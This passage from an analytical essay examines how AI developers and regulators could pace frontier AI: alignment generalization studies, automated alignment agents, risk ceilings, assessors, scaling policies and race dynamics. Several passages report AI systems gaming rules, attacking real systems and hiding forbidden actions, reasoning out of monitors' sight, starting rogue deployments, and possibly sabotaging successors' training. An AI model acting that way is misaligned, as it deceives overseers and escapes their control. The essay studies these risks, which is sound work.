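These experiments show that models can apply some lessons in situations very different from the training examples. But the experiments only tested transfer from one kind of situation to another, in models that could not have taken control in either. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods perform as models grow. Anthropic saw improvements when it applied the methods to its larger models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, but it changed other parts of the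 training at the same time. The researchers do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say that Anthropic's tests cannot rule out catastrophic actions in situations that nobody has tried.

A later assessment from Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since the May study found that some methods carried over and others did not. But the successes came from carefully chosen experiments, and Lindsey's assessment covers the company's wider experience, so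 Lindsey's is probably the better guide to what developers should expect by default.

If good methods are rare, searching for them faster would help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this search. The agents worked on ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five tests. A separate check rejected any method that noticeably reduced the model's general abilities.

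The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for a form of cheating called reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. All ten failures also became less common on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Results from optimizing for a single test did not carry over, which fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that varied training generalizes better.

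The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%. This comparison overstates the difference in research skill, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It does show the value of being able to try many times easily, which is possible only when a failed attempt does no harm.

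In a test closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. A weaker system can therefore help align a stronger one. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the difference in ability was small, and the comparison covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

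Their approach also needs a reliable score, so it cannot search for a way to fix a failure that nobody knows how to measure or that is too rare to appear in a test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, examines a plan in which AI agents build the safety case for each new generation of agents and gradually take over the research. It argues that the plan could convince people that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. When humans cannot judge the work well, honest mistakes can pass from one generation's safety case to the next.

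Deliberate cheating may also become harder to notice. Chen and colleagues caught the agents breaking or gaming the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had found most cases because the model still tended to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but developers will also have to establish how far those methods can be trusted.

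Lessons from released systems could increase the later risk if developers trust them wrongly. In the two-stage example, studying a system in use was better than rushing if it had more than a 10% chance of producing lessons that carried over, assuming that a failed lesson left the later risk at 30%. If developers trusted the failed lesson and dropped other precautions, raising the later risk to 40%, the required chance would be about 46%. Developers can lower that threshold by keeping the other precautions until they have checked the lesson on the new system, under conditions where a mistake is still survivable.

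## How much risk could be allowed at each stage?

If people accept some danger at each stage of AI development so that they can learn from it, someone has to decide how much to allow. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after AI workers had called for ways to slow development, and it includes a number. As an example, regulators might let each leading company create up to a 1% existential risk per month. That ceiling is one of four options in the proposal:

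- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Companies might, for instance, have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power. A company might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making its models more capable.
- A lag on the models used for AI research. Companies could use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
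- A risk ceiling. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require the company to stay below a limit.

The AI Futures Project considers the pause a stopgap. It thinks the ceiling would be the best rule if governments could run it well. Until they can, it would use either the minimum shares or the lag.

Auditors could check fairly easily how much computing power goes to customers. Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of that research and give the results to its rivals. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make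 the safety work less relevant to their real systems.

The lag would probably give the public access to each model before the company used it to build the next one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that capabilities could build up in the meantime without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to tell when a model's training had ended.

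Fixed shares of computing power create most of their extra time early, while systems are still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project most wants extra time late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. A risk ceiling also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model. Unlike the adaptive speed limit discussed earlier, a risk ceiling limits danger rather than a technology's scale, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

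### Where the 1% comes from

The AI Futures Project's example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With a risk ceiling, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Dividing this risk among three leading companies gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

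All these numbers are judgments, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Other forecasters give much lower figures. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher's answer is between 5% and 10%.

The 1% figure also depends on how long the period lasts. A total risk of 40% corresponds to a summed hazard of 0.51, which three companies at 1% a month would reach in 17 months, about the length of the period at full speed. But the rule is meant to slow companies down, and if it added a year, the period would last 30 months. An average of 1% a month per company would then allow a total risk of 59%. The table shows the average limit for several totals, assuming three companies and 30 months.

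| Total risk accepted | Average limit per company per month |
|---|---|
| 59% | 1% |
| 40% | 0.57% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 2% | 0.02% |

The last row, which matches Scott Aaronson's 2% limit, would require a ceiling about 45 times lower than the AI Futures Project's example.

A limit for each company also lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. Six companies at 1% a month would create an 83% risk over 30 months. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American rocket regulators dealt with a similar problem. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, so that a new company would have to fit within the existing total.

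The AI Futures Project itself calls its threshold "enormously high" in one sense. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the disaster could kill or permanently disempower all of humanity, not just the people on one aircraft.

The two limits come from different kinds of reasoning. Aviation regulators decided how safe flying should be, and manufacturers have to meet that standard before anyone boards. The AI Futures Project bases its example on what the United States could achieve without China's cooperation. It would relax the limit if China sped up and might tighten it if China introduced similar rules. Its 1% is therefore an estimate of how far one country could reduce the danger. Someone who thinks a 40% risk is indefensible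 can accept that estimate and still conclude that nobody should enter the period.

### Why a ceiling and a deadline may conflict

A government that fears a rival will want to limit delay as well as danger. Gan asks whether it could promise both. In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model. The hazard per month is

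λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S).

Here h is the current model's state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability grows. Both h and k depend on how capable the model is. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard, so doing this twice would reduce a hazard of 4% a month to 1% a month.

Nobody has measured safety productivity, meaning how much safety research lowers the hazard. Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's example by assuming that the fall from 75% to 40% comes from one year of ordinary safety research at the start. Under this assumption, a month of such research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan states the other results relative to this fitted value, which depends on two guesses.

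Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. At full speed, the hazard stays below this ceiling for the first 13 months and then climbs steeply, so that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

The final model is the hardest to make safe enough. Without any safety knowledge, just operating it would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about eleven days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Putting all computing power into safety research makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because the returns diminish. At that pace, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

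The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. If research is as productive as the fitted value, the learning takes 17.2 months and meets the deadline. If research is half as productive, the learning takes 34 months and the developer must break one of the promises. The developer can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

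A regulator who writes the rules before knowing how productive safety research is can therefore guarantee both promises only if it can rule out productivity below some known level. Without that lower bound, safety research might be so unproductive that no amount of pausing or reordering would produce the knowledge in time.

This problem remains even with a lower estimate of the overall danger. In Gan's scenario, if the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the ceiling that used up the same year of delay would be about 0.12% per company per month. The required productivity stays the same because the hazard and the ceiling fall together. An optimist who kept the 1.6% ceiling would let companies take far more risk than they needed to.

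### Learning first and then catching up

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough if the developer learns first and then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed.

For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capability. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. Capability research would have taken half of the original amount, which is now one eighth of the total. The developer can therefore put one eighth into capability research, reaching each level exactly a year later than it otherwise would have, and put the other seven eighths into safety.

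This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted productivity. Both are far below the AI Futures Project's 40%, mainly because the developer does much more safety research under this plan than in the ordinary year Gan used to match that figure. Gan has neither a plan that works for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69 nor a proof that none exists.

Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Gan calculates that they would lose all the value of the first two years of service but only 13% of the value of the first five, because service would be much better and more plentiful once it resumed. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling. But a company with no customers for that long might be unable to pay for the new chips, and the second stage would not work as planned without them. Governments or investors would have to cover the cost.

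Customers lose much less service if the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. The developer then learns for only seven and a half months. While it catches up, it uses 21% of its computing power for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose about 4% of their service over five years, although they still lose about half of it in the first two. The remaining risk is again 8%. The better evidence about safety research improves service without lowering risk, because the plan that loses the least service does only as much safety work as the ceiling requires.

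The plan to learn first also depends on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. Gan finds that if half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the plan requires productivity above the fitted value. In Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly, so a regulator should take the possibility of such a loss seriously.

### When it is better to learn later

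If knowledge about current models becomes less useful as models improve, researchers may do better to wait for a stronger model to study. Safety research may also become more productive with better AI, as Bostrom assumes in his argument for a late pause. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause during which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. The table gives the total risk after the pause for each starting date, compared with 75% without a pause.

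| Safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

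Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes occur together, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, and it happens while the current model is still fairly safe to operate. Whether lessons carry over matters much more than when the pause starts, since losing half the knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk.

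A monthly ceiling on risk can rule out the best date to start a pause. In the last case in the table, suppose the ceiling is 15% a month for the whole industry. A pause that starts in month 9 gives the lowest total risk, 27%, but monthly risk later exceeds the ceiling because too much of the knowledge gained during the pause fades before the final models arrive. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep every month below the ceiling, and the best of these leaves a total risk of about 32%. The regulator would prevent a very dangerous month near the end but raise the overall chance of catastrophe.

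A ceiling alone also does little to limit the total risk. A developer that stayed exactly at Gan's main ceiling for 30 months would create a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% from going at full speed. The plans described above do much better because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan suggests that a limit on summed hazard would control the total directly. A company that used up its allowance early would have none left for the most dangerous models, so it would have a reason to keep hazard low at first.

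If safety research is less productive than expected, fixed shares of computing power keep the dates predictable but can allow more risk than planned, while a ceiling limits the monthly risk but can lengthen the delay. In Gan's scenario, companies under the ceiling would need 25 months of delay if research were half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival would probably abandon the ceiling long before such a delay ended.

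Fixed rules can do harm in the same circumstances. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the total risk by about 5 percentage points, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models. The research lag would raise it by about 17 points, because most of the delay it causes comes near the end, when operating a model is most dangerous.

Gan also tried the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. The minimum shares lowered the total risk every time, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. These results weaken the AI Futures Project's case for treating a ceiling as the ideal rule. A ceiling can lower risk more than minimum shares can, but it is a worse choice for a regulator who knows little about safety research and wants to be reasonably sure of lowering risk at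 least somewhat.

### Who could estimate the risk?

Real assessors would have to estimate the hazard that Gan's regulator can observe. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that emerged after the model's release showed that it could not do such research in key fields.

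The review shows that outsiders with good access can find mistakes in a company's reasoning, but also that assessors are far from being able to enforce a numerical limit. They were judging whether the risk from an existing model was "very low", and the decisive evidence came after the model's release. To apply a 1% ceiling, they would need to quantify the risk over the coming months, including from models that nobody has trained yet.

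METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a broader exercise with similar limits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The AI Futures Project, whose own proposal would require numerical risk estimates, points out that the report contains none. Estimating a monthly chance of takeover from METR's finding would also require guessing how often agents would try, whether anyone would notice and how much power they could gain.

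The AI Futures Project would combine the estimates of several assessors in a weighted average. Suppose five assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.18%, so the company exceeds a 1% limit, although four of the five assessors think it is well below that limit. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with one who said 0.5%, the average would fall to 0.28%. The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than anything the company did to improve safety. Using the median would make the result more stable, but it would ignore a single assessor who had noticed a real danger.

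Experience would do little to settle who was right, since even if three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, there would be a 70% chance of getting through a year without one. Assessors could build a track record by predicting smaller events, such as how often models evade restrictions. This would show whether they understood the early steps toward a takeover, though not whether they were right about the last ones.

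Companies would also press for low estimates. METR is unusually open about how much it relies on companies' cooperation. Any of the four companies in its pilot could have left without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but the pilot was voluntary, and an assessor whose estimate could halt a company's training would face much stronger pressure.

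Readers of the AI Futures Project post suggested a remedy from banking, where examiners have a legal right of access. Applying this to AI companies would require legislation. One reader estimated that Congress and a new agency would need four to six years to establish an enforceable rule, while another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both could be right, since a government can order a pause much faster than it can train assessors to judge a 1% risk. This supports the AI Futures Project's advice to begin with simple rules and start preparing the assessors now.

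The AI Futures Project admits that a hostile government could use legal powers based on risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because bias in an assessor's judgment would be hard to prove. A rule setting a fixed share of computing power applies equally to every company, and outsiders can check compliance more easily.

### Limits that move when companies reach them

Most AI companies that set limits use capability thresholds. They name an ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. The track record of these thresholds gives some idea of how well a risk ceiling might work.

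Anthropic introduced the first such policy in September 2023, saying it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026. It explained that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

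That delay would be a serious problem for a monthly ceiling, which requires a new risk assessment every month. Anthropic says it has added the safeguards as a precaution when the evidence was unclear. A company can do this when the safeguards are manageable, but it will find caution much harder when that means stopping development.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also argued for the change because the old policy gave it a reason not to notice when a model had crossed a threshold, since declaring this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The new version also removed a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold applies to AI that could compress two years of progress into one year.

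Anthropic had made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards. According to its policy's change log, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own safety framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

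Revising a limit does not always weaken it. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first, especially the loss of the pause, but came to prefer openness about real constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

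Their argument defends Anthropic's honesty well, but it also shows how little the original limit protected people. Anyone who accepted the risk of earlier models because the company would stop at a certain point was relying on a promise that it could withdraw as that point approached. A ceiling set by law would be harder to change, though the AI Futures Project's version would still loosen if China sped up. A regulator could reduce the temptation to loosen a limit by requiring companies to propose any change before testing the next model, when they do not yet know whether it would pass.

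### The case for stating a number anyway

Companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, even if they never say how much. Stating a number would at least let outsiders object to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. The developer had promised to keep risks at an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that meant, and it had no standard for the risk from misaligned AI.

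Koessler and colleagues give several further arguments for risk thresholds. Companies that choose a limit in advance cannot decide afterward that whatever they found is acceptable. A common measure, such as expected deaths, lets them compare dangers and spend their safety budget where it does the most good. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a detailed rule may lock in methods that soon become outdated.

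Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are less uncertain than estimates of the harm it may cause. This is sensible advice for dangers such as cyberattacks, where people can collect data on attempts and losses. It helps less with loss of control, because nobody knows how likely a takeover is at a given level of capability.

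They also warn that many companies count only marginal risk, the amount their own model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines. Three companies could each describe their marginal risk as negligible while the total risk was very high, so a ceiling should apply to the total.

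A safety case could support a risk ceiling or partly replace it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a goal, such as keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. It then breaks the claim that the system meets this goal into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

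This assumption changes the effect of uncertainty. Under a risk ceiling, an assessor who has no idea how dangerous a system is may still estimate the risk at 0.5%, and the company may proceed. If the company has to present a safety case, not knowing how dangerous the system is counts against it. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics said companies were following design rules without asking whether their systems were safe as a whole.

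Critics reply that safety cases can create false confidence, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to detect. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which stops working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a much more dangerous system is safe. Requiring a convincing case could therefore amount to an indefinite ban, with the drawbacks of waiting that Carlsmith warned about.

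Nuclear regulators in Britain use two cutoffs, as Koessler and colleagues describe. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A similar duty for AI would give companies a reason to reduce risk below the maximum allowed.

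Gan's two plans show what that duty might require. Both stay within the ceiling if safety research is as productive as the fitted value implies. Under the first, customers lose about 4% of five years' service and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. Under the second, they lose 13% and the remaining risk is 2%. A company that had to meet only the ceiling would choose the first plan. To justify that choice under the additional duty, it would have to argue that losing another nine percentage points of service was grossly out of proportion to a six-point reduction in the risk of permanently losing control of AI.

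## Does competition justify a risk that a rival would take anyway?

A company that keeps to a strict risk limit may lose its lead to one that has no limit. AI developers often give this as a reason to continue development. They argue that if somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, the total risk is lower when a careful developer builds it first, even though that developer adds some risk of its own.

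The argument depends on the distinction between an action's absolute risk and how much the action changes the total risk. In Carlsmith's example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. A 50% risk of extinction would normally be indefensible. But winning lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is certain to go ahead, and raises it by 40 points if the rival would have held back.

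Because the possible harm is four times the possible benefit, racing lowers the expected risk only if a country is more than 80% sure that its rival will go ahead anyway. That threshold assumes the country will win the race. If it has an even chance of winning, it has to be about 89% sure. The benefit could also disappear if the rival would be more careful without a competitor. If the rival's risk then fell below 50%, dropping out would be safer than racing.

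The argument is strongest when a careful developer can also do useful safety work at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the feared rival could be Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. At most one of them can be the most careful, so most developers who rely on the argument must be wrong about at least one rival.

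### Why the race may be a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies because any company that slows down alone risks losing. Carlsmith thinks this comparison can make cooperation look harder than it is.

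Whether competition justifies the risk depends on how much each country values winning. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to a country, a future under its own leadership is worth 1, and a future under its rival's leadership is worth 0.5. If neither country races and humanity survives, the result is a shared order worth 0.75. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. With Carlsmith's extinction risks, the expected values for one country are as follows.

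| Its choice | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hold back | 0.20 | 0.675 |

A country does better by matching its rival. If the rival races, racing gives the country a chance to win and slightly lowers the risk of extinction. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 points of extinction risk for a somewhat better future. If the rival sees the race the same way, both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

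Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will too. If the country cared only about avoiding extinction, that threshold would fall to 11%. Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces that its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to race.

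Some beliefs turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a country thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction, and values a future under its rival's leadership at less than about 0.11, racing is best whatever the rival does. Racing would also be best in both cases if all three extinction risks were a tenth as large, although both countries would still do slightly better by holding back together. A country that doubts safety research, and expects mutual restraint to leave the risk at 33% or higher, would have no reason to hold back when its rival did.

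Carlsmith describes a worse case, in which one side does not believe in the danger. That side will race regardless, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down. But a two-way race may be more dangerous than either project alone, because either system could escape control. If such a race carried more than about a 73% risk of extinction, holding back would be better even if the rival raced.

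The argument also depends on who the rival is. Carlsmith is more optimistic about competition within one country than between countries, because solving coordination problems between private companies is part of a government's normal job. No comparable authority exists over countries, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable. If an American company says it has to race against other American companies, Congress could therefore solve that problem.

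### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also conclude that self-interest can lead countries to stop. In their model, a leading state and a trailing state each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to maximize safety. The outcome follows one of four patterns, depending on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain they are about what superintelligence requires, and how bad losing control of it would be.

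| Pattern | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | The trailing state sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are evenly matched |

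The trust pattern is Carlsmith's stag hunt. In a simplified case, two evenly matched states each have an even chance of winning safely if both pause. A state that races alone is sure to win unless it loses control, which has a 15% chance of happening, and the loser gets nothing. If a safe win is worth 1 and losing control is worth −C, racing alone has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing has an expected value of 0.5. Pausing is better if losing control is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Most people would probably say that extinction is far worse than that, but a government that doubts the 15% figure might still race.

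Subversion is the most troubling pattern for anyone who wants a careful leader to go first, because the leader's pause gives a reckless rival a chance to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. A leader could therefore make pausing safer by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI, since the trailing state would have less to fear from losing.

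Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium now, but expect it to grow as governments take the danger more seriously. They also think self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but not always sufficient, because countries may be unable to verify what their rivals are doing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with" its safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise in an August 2026 letter asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop development. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

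By then, Anthropic had dropped the promise. Its 2026 policy focuses on the risk from the whole industry instead of the absolute risk from its own models. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. It also recommends stronger measures for all developers, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen.

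An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stopped believing that it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

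The first is slowing down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The second resembles the cooperative choice in a stag hunt. Anthropic no longer promises to slow down even if that means falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "dropping out of the race".

This is a reasonable response to competitors' behavior, but the promise is much narrower than it looks. A lead allows a delay only as long as the lead itself, which Bostrom estimates at a few months between companies and which is about a year between the United States and China in Gan's scenario. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second commitment. The policy therefore promises no delay in a close race with at least one reckless company, which is the situation people worry about most. Both commitments also require Anthropic to have clear or strong evidence before they apply, so uncertainty favors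 continuing. If every company adopted the same policy, all of them might continue because none could be sure about the others.

Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in the July 2026 version. In April, the company had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this gives competitors no commitment to rely on.

The change also made later promises less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change written in a personal capacity, points to the old policy's escape clause but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on that post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In a stag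 hunt, companies that doubt each other's promises have more reason to race.

### What OpenAI did at its critical threshold

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached a Critical level of capability, until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

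The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but a reckless company can still lower the standard for a more careful one.

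OpenAI first invoked the Critical threshold in August 2026. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told reporters the company had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

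On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. The company restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

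OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But anyone who read "halt further development" as a complete stop would have been disappointed. OpenAI set the new requirements itself and decided when it had met them. It had written in the framework that it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still promising to do so.

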